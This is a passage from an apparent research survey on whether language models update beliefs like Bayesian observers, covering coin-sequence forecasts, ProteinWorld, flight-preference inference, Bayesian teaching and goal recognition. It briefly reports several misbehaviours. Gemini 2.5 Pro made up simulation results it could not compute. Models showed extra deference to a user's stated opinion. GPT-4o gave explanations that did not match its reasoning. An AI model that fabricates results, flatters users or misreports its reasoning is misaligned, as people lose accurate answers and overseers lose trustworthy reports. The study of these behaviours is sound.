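The halving predictor's extra loss averages 0.092 bits across the three orders in the table. The average of its three forecasts is 0.65, close to the Bayesian 0.60, and has an extra loss of only 0.007 bits, so nearly all the predictor's error comes from the order of the visits.

Chlon and colleagues gave two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model random sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Loss per forecast was higher than the Bayesian predictor's by 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. Averaging over different orderings of a sequence reduced these gaps to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. Both models are therefore close to Bayesian on simple sequences, even for a single ordering.

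A model could achieve much of this by counting. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with those of a predictor that just repeats the observed frequencies. After one symbol from a set of four, that predictor assigns the other three zero probability, whereas the models still gave them substantial probability. But the models were about as close to a predictor that adds one to every count before calculating the frequencies. That rule is Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, so it is impossible to tell from the outputs whether a model weighs hypotheses or counts symbols.

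Chlon and colleagues also identified a part of Qwen2.5-7B's activations that carried the counts, and they copied it between sequences with different numbers of ones. This restored 85 to 88 per cent of the difference between the two forecasts, measured in log-odds, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The network therefore uses the counts it encodes, at least for coin-like sequences.

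The order effects came from the way transformers represent position. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without position information, the order of the flips made no difference. Each of the four common ways of encoding position brought the effects back, though they remained tiny.

Order effects were not always tiny in language models. On factual questions with up to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over orders reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by about 0.15 bits per token. The reduction for Llama-3.1-8B was a tenth of that. Being right on average over orders also helps little when a person's choices appear in only one order, in one conversation. The order of people's choices is often informative too, so a good observer should not always ignore it. For example, someone who goes to the café twice and then to the library five times may have changed their mind.

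### Stated posteriors

The coin experiments read forecasts directly from token probabilities. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) instead asked a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior separately, then compared that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the stated prior and likelihoods. Whether they matched depended on how the model was asked to incorporate the evidence. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned heuristic.

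The heuristic updates often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian ones, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. For example, suppose a model assigns a prior of 0.50 to a walker heading for the library and a probability of 0.88 to walkers stepping towards their destination. After one step towards the library, it gives a posterior of 0.70, although its own figures imply 0.88. If real walkers step the right way only 62 per cent of the time, the correct posterior is 0.62, so the model's inconsistent answer of 0.70 is more accurate than 0.88.

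Inconsistent updating doesn't always improve forecasts. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) reports that models often forecast better before receiving extra information than after. When betting on prediction markets, the models also often went against their stated beliefs.

How much a model updates can also depend on who provides the evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated probabilities when a user expressed an opinion with those when an unnamed third party expressed the same opinion. An opinion can be legitimate evidence, so some shift is reasonable in both cases. The comparison isolates any extra shift towards the user's view, which they found in several models. A system with this bias that infers what people want could give too much weight to what users say about themselves and too little to what they do.

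### Bets, animals and invented proteins

In most of these tests, models were asked to answer without writing out intermediate steps. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) also tested models in reasoning mode, where they write out those steps before answering.

They first tested for Dutch books, using 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions about politics, business and other events. Ten scenarios tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite summed to one, ten whether a stricter version of an event was rated no more probable than a looser one, and ten whether two wordings of the same question got the same answer. When asked each question in a separate chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55 per cent chance that someone else would. It gave Russia a 60 per cent chance of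 controlling at least 70 per cent of the Donbas by a certain date, but an 80 per cent chance of controlling at least 75 per cent.

Across separate chats, the violation rate exceeded 50 per cent for nearly every combination of model and rule. When related questions came in the same chat, it fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers included some randomness, so even a model with coherent beliefs would produce violations across chats. Within a chat, a model can fit each answer to its earlier ones. The results show that these models can apply the rules of probability, but not that they hold the same beliefs from one chat to the next.

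The next test was the game of Twenty Questions, with 40 target animals. Five models without reasoning kept a changing list of candidate animals and rated how well each fitted all the answers so far. To test whether these overall ratings agreed with a model's separate judgments about each answer, the experimenters asked the same model how likely each answer would be for each animal, then multiplied the likelihoods for each animal to get a reference.

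ProteinWorld, an environment Filbry and colleagues created, has an external reference instead. In each of five invented worlds, a model chooses among six experiments to identify which of eight fictional proteins it is studying. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each protein's attributes, and how those attributes affect the results. Because the names and numbers are new, the model cannot rely on remembered facts.

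Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially from the reference after a few experiments or questions. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did. Some of the weaker models almost never identified the animal.

In one example, a model must judge which of four proteins an experiment measured, given an attribute value of −1.47. The attribute has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 for Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. The probability densities at the measured value are 0.354 and 0.012, and the other two candidates are practically ruled out. With equal priors, Xylocorein's posterior is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B picked the right protein but gave it a probability of only 0.643, an error typical of the stronger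 models. With reasoning, it wrote out the densities, applied Bayes' rule and got 0.967.

Reasoning brought all three models that supported it close to the exact posterior throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent's success. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips or calculations that ran out of space. Reasoning also helped considerably in Twenty Questions, where Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

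In the hard version, attributes depend on one another in ways that leave no formula for the posterior. The usual solution is to simulate many random cases and average the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method unprompted, but it had no way to run code and made up the simulation's results. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from typical values and wrongly ruled out two proteins. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation. The table shows its posteriors in an example with four proteins and two experiments.

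| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With code, Gemini's performance over the full set of hard worlds matched the Bayesian agent's.

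These results also weaken the case for building Bayes' rule into a separate program around the model. BED-LLM, a 2026 system by Choudhury and colleagues, uses a language model only to estimate individual likelihoods and combines them outside the model. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM for Twenty Questions and found that three current models with reasoning did about as well when they handled the whole process themselves.

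### Written calculation and implicit updating

A model that writes out likelihoods and multiplies them is performing Bayesian inference explicitly. This is in-context learning in the broad sense, because the model's weights are fixed and the evidence is in its prompt. But the theory that Xie and colleagues proposed is about an implicit weighing of hidden causes in the forward pass, the single run through the network's layers that produces each forecast. A successful written calculation is little evidence for this implicit weighing. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave 0.967 with reasoning on and 0.643 with it off, using the same weights.

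Failure without reasoning is not strong evidence against implicit updating either. To state a probability in ProteinWorld, a model must read means and variances as digits and evaluate several exponential functions, with only a fixed number of layers per token. Predicting a coin requires little more than counting, and Qwen2.5 came very close to the Bayesian forecast on that task. Implicit updating may work well when a simple summary of the evidence is enough but fail when the calculation is long. Inverse planning could easily be one of the long calculations because, as Andreas noted, it can require an extended search through possible plans.

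Reasoning and code could help with such a calculation, but they cannot supply the likelihood it needs. ProteinWorld states the likelihood in the prompt, and Twenty Questions takes it from the model's own answers. But nobody states the probability that a walker with a certain goal will take a certain step, or that a traveller with certain preferences will choose a certain flight. A model that assumes walkers pursue their goals more reliably than they do will be overconfident even if its arithmetic is correct, and no test of internal consistency would detect the mistake.

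In poker, an opponent's bets are evidence about their cards, but how strong that evidence is depends on how they play. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's stated beliefs with two Bayesian references, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the first, which suggests that it gave too little weight to the opponent's actions. But the second reference depends on an assumption about the opponent's strategy, so a gap between it and the model's beliefs could mean either that the model updated badly or that it updated correctly on a different assumption about how the opponent plays.

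## Inferring a user's preferences from choices

Unlike researchers who study poker opponents, those who simulate the other person know the likelihood and can calculate the exact posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a flight recommendation task with a simulated user, in which a language model has to learn from the user's choices which flights to recommend. The task is a very direct test of whether in-context learning can infer intentions, because the model has to infer what somebody wants from what they do.

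### The flight task

In the original version, from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), people played both roles. One player, the user, received secret weights for eight features of a flight, such as airline and price. Both players saw three flights, and the user described the one that scored best under the secret weights. In later rounds with new flights, the other player, the assistant, could choose a flight immediately or ask for another description. Choosing correctly without help earned more points, so users had a reason to explain their general preferences.

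A user's wording can reveal more than the choice itself. Someone who picks an expensive JetBlue flight may like JetBlue or may like expensive flights. If they ask for "the JetBlue flight", the airline is the more likely reason. Lin and colleagues built this into the likelihood:

P(words | θ) = α × P_flight(words | θ) + (1 − α) × P_taste(words | θ)

Here θ is the user's weights. P_flight is the probability of the words if the user only wants to get the right flight this time, P_taste is the probability of the words if the user is describing general preferences, and α sets the balance between the two. With this likelihood, Bayesian inference was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as descriptions of a flight.

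*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) removes the descriptions so that the user's choices are the only evidence. Its assistant cannot ask questions, but an assistant can in the flight task that *Value of Information* (2026) describes.

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. The simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. A negative weight on price, for example, means that the user prefers cheap flights. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, which gives 624 users after leaving out the one who is indifferent to everything. A flight's value to a user is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature, and the user always picks the flight with the highest value.

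After each of the five rounds of conversation, Qiu and colleagues also tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, this time without telling it which flights the user wanted.

Their Bayesian reference, the Bayesian Assistant, initially assigns equal probability to all 624 sets of weights. Because the users never make mistakes, the likelihood is 1 if a set of weights would have led to the observed choice and 0 if not. This is the likelihood for a Boltzmann-rational agent with infinite β. Each choice therefore rules out some of the sets and leaves the others equally likely. The Bayesian Assistant recommends the flight with the highest value under the average of the remaining sets.

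### An example with two features

Suppose that only price and duration matter and that there are four candidate users, each with a prior probability of 0.25. The first flight is cheap but long, the second is in between, and the third is short but expensive. The user picks the second.

| Candidate user (weights on price, duration) | Value of flight 1 (price 0.1, duration 0.9) | Value of flight 2 (0.3, 0.4) | Value of flight 3 (1.0, 0.1) | Posterior |
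|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only price matters (−1, 0) | −0.10 | −0.30 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Mostly price (−1, −0.5) | −0.55 | −0.50 | −1.05 | 0.5 |
| Mostly duration (−0.5, −1) | −0.95 | −0.55 | −0.60 | 0.5 |
| Only duration matters (0, −1) | −0.90 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

Someone who cared only about price would have picked flight 1, and someone who cared only about duration would have picked flight 3. The weights of the two remaining candidates average −0.75 on each feature.

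In the next round, the first flight has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.7, the second has a price of 0.5 and a duration of 0.3, and the third is poor on both. With the average weights, the first is worth −0.675 and the second −0.60, so the Bayesian Assistant recommends the second. A user who cares mostly about duration will agree, but one who cares mostly about price will want the first, which is worth −0.55 to them, compared with −0.65 for the second. The recommendation therefore has an even chance of being wrong, but the user's answer will show which candidate is right.

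In the full task, the Bayesian Assistant matches the user's choice 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. These scores are slightly below the maximum possible, because the assistant picks the flight with the highest expected value, while the test counts exact matches with the user's choice. Eighty of the 624 candidate sets of weights are exactly half of another set, so the two always lead to the same choices and can't be told apart, however many choices the user makes. Ng and Russell identified this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, but it does no harm here, because users with either set of weights want the same flights.

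### Models without special training

Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025. They also recruited 720 people to play the assistant. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round (%) | After five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 58 |
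| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models learned little or nothing after the first round. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which gained 13 percentage points and finished well ahead of the people, though 23 points behind the Bayesian Assistant. People improved more than most of the models, but often relied on simple rules such as recommending the cheapest flight. The comparison with people is approximate, because Qiu and colleagues scored people on the flights in the conversation and not on the 100 new sets.

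Several attempts to help Gemma 2 9B failed. Asking it to reason step by step gave an accuracy of 39 per cent, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds left accuracy at 37 per cent. Replacing times and prices with the scaled numbers did not help either, so the model's problem was not misreading the flight descriptions.

In the most revealing attempt, Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the answer to the inference problem by putting the Bayesian Assistant's posterior into the prompt in words, listing how likely the user was to have each preference. Its accuracy was still only 38 per cent. They also asked the model to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from those ratings outside the model. This raised accuracy from 37 to 48 per cent without the posterior in the prompt, and from 38 to 62 per cent with it. The model was therefore poor at inferring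 preferences, and also failed to use preferences it could report.

Part of the gap between the models and the Bayesian Assistant comes from their different assumptions. The prompt specifies that the user's preferences stay the same, but not that as many users want long, expensive flights as short, cheap ones. A model trained on ordinary text will reasonably have a prior that most travellers want cheap flights. Gemma 2 9B did worse the further a user's preferences were from its own prior. When Qiu and colleagues gave the simulated users preferences that real people had reported, Gemma's accuracy rose to around 60 per cent.

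They then recruited 500 people as users, who stated their preferences and chose flights in five rounds. The untrained models made good recommendations after a single round but did not improve as they saw more choices. In a version that scored recommendations against people's stated preferences, Gemma 2 9B got worse over the rounds. Its prior suited these users, but it did not learn from their choices. A company that tested such a model on typical customers could easily conclude that it was learning each customer's preferences when it was only recommending what most people like.

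A different prior can explain a poor start, but not a lack of progress over 30 rounds. A Bayesian observer with a biased prior would still improve, as long as the prior gave the user's true preferences some probability.

Newer or larger models may well do better. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models accumulated evidence better and that models' updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior. One of their tasks presents the evidence through a user's persona, so the model has to infer both the persona and the hidden quantity behind it. Step-by-step prompting failed on Gemma 2 9B, but that is weak evidence about models trained to reason at length, since reasoning brought such models close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld. Checking 624 sets of weights against five choices is long but simple arithmetic, and a model that can run code could do it exactly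 if it generated the right set of candidates.

### Bayesian teaching

Qiu and colleagues next tried to train models to make the inference themselves, without writing it out. They used fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples, in this case 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. Training took about an hour per model on four graphics processors.

They compared two kinds of example, which produced the two versions of Gemma that Tsvilodub and colleagues later studied. In oracle teaching, the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants. In Bayesian teaching, the recommendations come from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. In both cases, the conversation also includes the user's actual choice.

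The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds for the original model, the oracle-taught version and the Bayes-taught version.

| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

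Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the model was scored against the correct answers. The two-feature example suggests why. After the user picks the middle flight, half of the remaining candidate preferences favor the first of the new flights and half favor the second. Oracle teaching trains the model to recommend the first flight in some conversations and the second in others, although the model has no way to tell these conversations apart. The Bayesian Assistant always makes the same recommendation after the same history, so the model can learn from its guesses what the evidence supports.

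In theory, the conflicting answers should average out. A model trained to minimise log loss on users' true choices should eventually learn the posterior predictive, as Ortega and colleagues showed. A few thousand conversations may contain too few similar histories for this to happen. But Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from fine-tuning on more examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

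The Bayesian Assistant's mistakes might help just by stopping the model from memorising its training examples. To test this, the researchers added random wrong answers to oracle teaching. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds was 45 per cent, compared with 61 per cent when it was taught with correct answers alone. Wrong recommendations are therefore useful only if they are reasonable given the evidence.

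In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report that Bayes-taught models agree with the Bayesian Assistant about 80 per cent of the time. These models also learn more from informative choices than from uninformative ones. A choice between two flights that differ only in price, for example, is clear evidence about how the user feels about price. The original Gemma did not show this effect. In the Bayes-taught version, the effect levelled off for the most informative sets of flights, and Qiu and colleagues concluded that even this model only approximates Bayesian inference.

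Learning to describe a user's preferences was not enough for Gemma to make good recommendations. When Qiu and colleagues trained it only on the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of the preferences, recommendations calculated from Gemma's ratings were right 79 per cent of the time, but the recommendations it made itself were right only 55 per cent of the time. Training on both the estimates and the recommendations raised the accuracy of Gemma's own recommendations to 78 per cent.

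### What transfers to new tasks

After Bayesian teaching, a model still infers a new user's preferences through in-context learning, applying an updating method it learned in training to evidence from the conversation. This is meta-learning, as with ToMnet, except that the network starts as a language model and learns from a Bayesian observer's recommendations.

However, the fine-tuning conversations covered all 624 sets of preferences. The models could have learned to recognise these particular kinds of user, like the memorising predictors that Wurgaft and colleagues studied, without learning to infer preferences in general. Results on other tasks are therefore important for checking whether the models learned the general skill.

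The hotel task differs only modestly from the flight task. Hotels also have four features (distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities), and the simulated users have the same kinds of weights. Web shopping is a harder test. The products are real, with long written descriptions, and a user might want a shirt that is machine washable or comes in a particular size. There are too many possible preferences to list, so there is no exact posterior for comparison. The flight-trained models still improved considerably, but models trained directly on shopping were more accurate, at 81 to 84 per cent.

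Learning to update like a Bayesian does not explain all the gains in shopping. Oracle teaching on flights also helped, and for Qwen it helped almost as much as Bayesian teaching, with no statistically significant difference. Both may work partly by showing the model that it should use the user's feedback at all. But Bayesian teaching had a clear advantage for Gemma and Llama, which suggests that something more specific also carried over from flights to shopping.

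### Four requirements for a Bayesian model

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the activations of these models in October 2026 and set four requirements, each more demanding than the last. The first three are familiar: the model must match the Bayesian Assistant, encode the Assistant's beliefs and use them. The fourth is that the model must turn its beliefs into a recommendation by the same expected-value calculation as the Assistant. The table shows the results for Gemma.

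| Requirement | Measure | Bayes-taught | Oracle-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like the Bayesian Assistant | Agreement with its recommendations | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Encodes its beliefs | KL divergence of decoded beliefs from the correct ones before the last round (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Uses those beliefs | Score after a new belief is injected (0.5 for a model that never changes its answer) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
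| Calculates the choice correctly | Agreement gained by doing the last step outside the model | 0.02 | 0.09 |

On the first requirement, the two versions differ in the kind of errors they make as well as how often they make them. When the Bayes-taught version made a wrong recommendation, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the Assistant's last choice 17 per cent. The oracle-taught version gave them 48 and 26 per cent, so its errors were less sensible. The Bayes-taught version's uncertainty also followed the Bayesian Assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either version's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, whereas order does affect many models on other kinds of evidence.

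For the second requirement, probes detected the beliefs in both fine-tuned versions from about layer 15 of Gemma's 42 onwards. On the original model, the probes did little better than a uniform guess, which has a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the feature. Either kind of fine-tuning therefore gave the model beliefs about the user, or at least made them much easier to read.

The third requirement separates the two versions most clearly. In about a third of the conversations, the injected belief should have changed the recommendation, and in the rest it should not have. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on these two groups. When the Bayes-taught version failed to follow a new belief, it usually kept its old recommendation. It responded more often when the new belief was very different from the old one, and when it did change its recommendation, the new recommendation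 was right about 84 per cent of the time. Injecting random patterns of the same size had almost no effect, so disturbing the network in general did not cause the changes.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also exchanged beliefs between the two versions. Injecting patterns from the Bayes-taught version raised the oracle-taught version's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the opposite exchange lowered the Bayes-taught version's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to improve both the beliefs and how the model uses them, since better beliefs alone did not bring the oracle-taught version up to 0.77. But the two networks may also encode the same belief slightly differently, in which case any pattern would lose some of its effect when moved.

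On the fourth requirement, the Bayes-taught version's small gain suggests that it was already using its beliefs roughly as well as it could. The oracle-taught version's larger gain means that it had encoded useful information about the user that it did not use in its recommendations.

### How the model combines the rounds

A Bayesian observer can update after every round and keep only the latest posterior, or wait until a recommendation is due and combine all the choices at once. Both methods give the same answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested which method is closer to what the Bayes-taught model does by blocking some of the connections through which attention moves information between tokens.

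Blocking connections so that each round could draw only on feedback from the round before, as step-by-step updating requires, reduced agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 0.84 to 0.56. Agreement fell less, to 0.68, when the final recommendation could draw directly on every earlier round but the earlier recommendations could not use the feedback. Blocking the same number of connections at random reduced agreement to between 0.28 and 0.38, roughly the level of guessing.

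The model therefore seems to work more by collecting evidence at the end than by keeping a running posterior, although each pattern blocked some connections the model needs. This fits the small transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, in which attention adds up contributions from many earlier tokens. Collecting evidence at the end may also explain why an injected belief had to cover so many tokens and layers to have any effect.

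### Verdict and limits

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that both fine-tuned models meet the first two requirements, while the original model meets none. The Bayes-taught model also partly meets the last two, but the oracle-taught model meets neither. They describe the Bayes-taught model as making good use of its encoded beliefs when it makes recommendations, though those beliefs are only roughly right. Some of this apparent error may come from the probes, which can detect only what is encoded linearly.

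The results for the last two requirements differ between models. Injected beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma, and in Qwen 2.5 7B the score was close to what a model that never changed its answer would get. Calculating the recommendation outside Qwen improved agreement by 0.07 for the Bayes-taught version and 0.06 for the oracle-taught one. In Qwen, then, Bayesian teaching improved the recommendations without improving how the model used its encoded beliefs. For Gemma, the experimenters chose which layers and tokens to inject beliefs into to suit the Bayes-taught version, so the score of 0.52 may understate how much the oracle-taught version uses its beliefs.

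Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and neither group tested Bayesian teaching on larger ones. Unlike real people, the simulated users in the training conversations never make mistakes. A single mistake by a user can make the Bayesian Assistant permanently rule out that user's true preferences. With real users, the Bayes-taught models did better than the Bayesian Assistant that had taught them.

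The Bayesian Assistant is also given every preference a simulated user could have. Its 624 candidates are sets of weights for likes and dislikes, and each set weighs four flight features separately. None of them can represent a traveller who minds a long flight only if it leaves at night. Preferences in web shopping are closer to being this varied, but Tsvilodub and colleagues studied only flights, so nobody has shown that the models encode and use beliefs about shoppers in the same way.

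## How well models infer goals and mental states from actions and stories

In the flight task, the user sees three flights and picks one, so each choice is complete in itself. But most actions are steps in a longer plan, and a single step, such as picking up a box, can serve many goals. To infer the goal, an observer has to work out which plans the step could belong to.

### Recognising a goal from part of a plan

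Researchers in AI planning call this problem goal recognition. The observer gets a description of the world, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, and has to identify the agent's goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on such problems without worked examples or extra training.

The problems came from four artificial worlds. In the largest group of problems, an agent stacks lettered blocks, and its goal is one of about 20 arrangements. Two other worlds, one with truck deliveries and one with robots working at a dock, have about seven possible goals each. The simplest, a campus, has two. The experimenters took a complete plan and kept between 10 and 100 per cent of its actions, chosen at random but left in order. The model gave each possible goal a score, with all scores summing to one,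 and named the goal with the highest score, or all of them if several tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

For comparison, they ran an algorithm based on landmarks. A landmark is an action that every plan for a certain goal must include. The algorithm works out the landmarks of each goal in advance, then calculates

score(G) = landmarks of G seen so far / all landmarks of G

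and picks the goal with the highest score. Suppose someone in a kitchen is making either tea, which has four landmarks, or instant noodles, which have three. Boiling water is a landmark for both. When the observer sees it, tea scores 1/4 and noodles 1/3, so the algorithm favours noodles. If the person then takes out a tea bag, tea rises to 2/4 and noodles stay at 1/3. These scores are not probabilities, and the early preference for noodles comes only from their shorter list. But the true goal's score tends to pull ahead as more of the plan becomes visible, so the algorithm's accuracy shows how much the actions reveal.

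The table gives accuracy over all four worlds. The last two columns compare results when 10 and 100 per cent of the actions are visible. Precision is the credit for a correct answer divided by the number of goals named, so naming four goals including the right one earns a quarter.

| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10 / 30 / 50 / 70 / 100% of actions seen (%) | Goals named | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
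| Landmark algorithm | 45 / 59 / 69 / 87 / 99 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 39 / 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 / 69 / 77 / 86 / 97 | 4.9 / 1.3 | 28 / 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 / 37 / 45 / 55 / 79 | 4.6 / 1.3 | 15 / 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 / 32 / 36 / 38 / 45 | 4.1 / 1.8 | 16 / 32 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3 / 7 / 7 / 21 / 25 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3 / 24 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, appears to beat the landmark algorithm when evidence is scarce, but it does so by naming nearly five goals at a time. Its precision is lower until almost the whole plan is visible, when it becomes the most precise of the five systems.

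GPT-4o's accuracy hardly differs between the two ends of the range. To see what this might mean, consider an observer who weights the evidence by a factor w:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × Σ log likelihood ratios

Each likelihood ratio compares how probable an action is under two candidate goals. For a Bayesian observer, w is 1, and every informative action tends to move the odds towards the true goal. If w is 0, the odds stay at their prior values, so the observer is right only when the goal that seemed most likely at the start is the true one, and seeing more actions does not improve its accuracy. Gusmão and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's flat curve as reliance on prior knowledge about which goals are plausible.

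The other columns suggest that GPT-4o's w is small but not zero. With the full plan visible, it named 1.8 goals on average instead of 4.1 and was right just as often. Shortening its list at random would have cut its accuracy by about half, so the extra actions must have helped it choose which goals to drop. Its prior may also have little to do with knowledge of the world, since nothing in the world makes one tower of lettered blocks more likely than another. GPT-4o also markedly favoured whichever goal came first in the list.

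How much each model wrote probably matters too. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to give its scores immediately. GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The gap between GPT-OSS and the other two resembles the one Filbry and colleagues found between the same model with and without reasoning. But length alone was not enough, since Qwen 3.5 wrote even more than GPT-OSS and often returned an empty answer.

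Some errors came from wrongly assuming that the record of actions was complete. The prompt did not mention that actions could be missing, so a record might show an agent putting down a block that it had never picked up. In one problem, GPT-OSS identified such a gap and ignored it, but in another it gave every goal the same score because it treated the sequence as impossible. Qwen 3.5 sometimes called the actions impossible and refused to answer. In Bayesian terms, these models used a likelihood that did not allow for unrecorded actions. Accuracy on partial plans therefore depends on whether a model assumed that actions could be missing, as well as on how well it inferred goals.

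This cannot explain the errors that remained when models were given the whole plan. In one case, GPT-5.4 was given every action and still got the final stack of ten blocks entirely wrong. An observer who loses track of the state cannot judge which goals an action serves, and plans in the dock-robot world are long, averaging 52 actions. In that world, GPT-5.4 recognised only 54 per cent of goals from full plans, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-OSS.

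The models' explanations do not reliably show how they reached their scores. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation was that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did.

### Inferring what a learner does not know

Teaching requires acting on an inference about somebody else, whereas goal recognition only requires naming a goal. A teacher's choice of what to teach can reveal the inference behind it, and *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses such choices to compare several explanations of how language models make them.

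In their task, a learner moves down a network of circles worth different numbers of points, and knows only some of the connections between them. The teacher sees every connection and one path the learner took, and may reveal one connection. In an example from the instructions, a learner earns 4 points by finishing at a circle worth 1, although the previous circle also connects to one worth 3. A learner who knew about that connection would have used it. Revealing it raises the learner's total to 6.

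The Bayes-Optimal Teacher applies inverse planning to what the learner knows. It calculates a posterior over K, the set of connections known to the learner, and values each connection x by

U(x) = Σ P(K | path) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

where V is the number of points that the learner can earn with that knowledge. One weaker version treats all sets of connections that make the path possible as equally likely, including those that contained a better path. It therefore misses the main clue, which is what the learner passed up. Another version ignores the path altogether. The rival explanations include a reward heuristic, which simply picks the connection whose two circles are worth the most, and rules that look for valuable routes without considering what the learner knows.

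Harootonian and colleagues ran 12 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through 40 networks many times. They fitted each explanation to the choices in each run and compared the fits, penalizing extra parameters. The Bayes-Optimal Teacher fitted most models best. Results for o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more mixed, with some runs closer to a heuristic. People were also more mixed, with one group teaching well by considering the learner's knowledge and another relying on simpler rules. Seven of the language models did worse on largely the same networks that people found hard, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89.

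The result is some of the best evidence that language models' choices can follow from inverse planning, because the researchers tested specific alternatives. But the prompt told the models to assume that the learner had taken the best path they knew, and gave several examples of good advice, so the models were given the likelihood and only had to apply it. Each learner also appeared only once, so the task does not test whether a model can accumulate evidence about a learner.

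Harootonian and colleagues add that a model could also have learned a shortcut that gives the Bayesian answer on most networks. To detect this, they suggest testing models on networks designed to make such shortcuts fail, and with learners who choose paths in unfamiliar ways.

In a second experiment, some of the models had to mark three connections that the learner probably did not know before choosing one to teach. They marked sensible connections, but this practice did not reliably improve their teaching on later networks, where the reward heuristic led to poor choices, and it made some models teach worse. The same exercise had helped people. Gemma showed a similar disconnect between preferences and recommendations in the flight task.

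### False-belief stories

Most research on language models' understanding of other minds uses short stories instead of networks or plans. The classic test is the false-belief task. Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted one such task, the Sally-Anne story about a moved object, for ToMnet.

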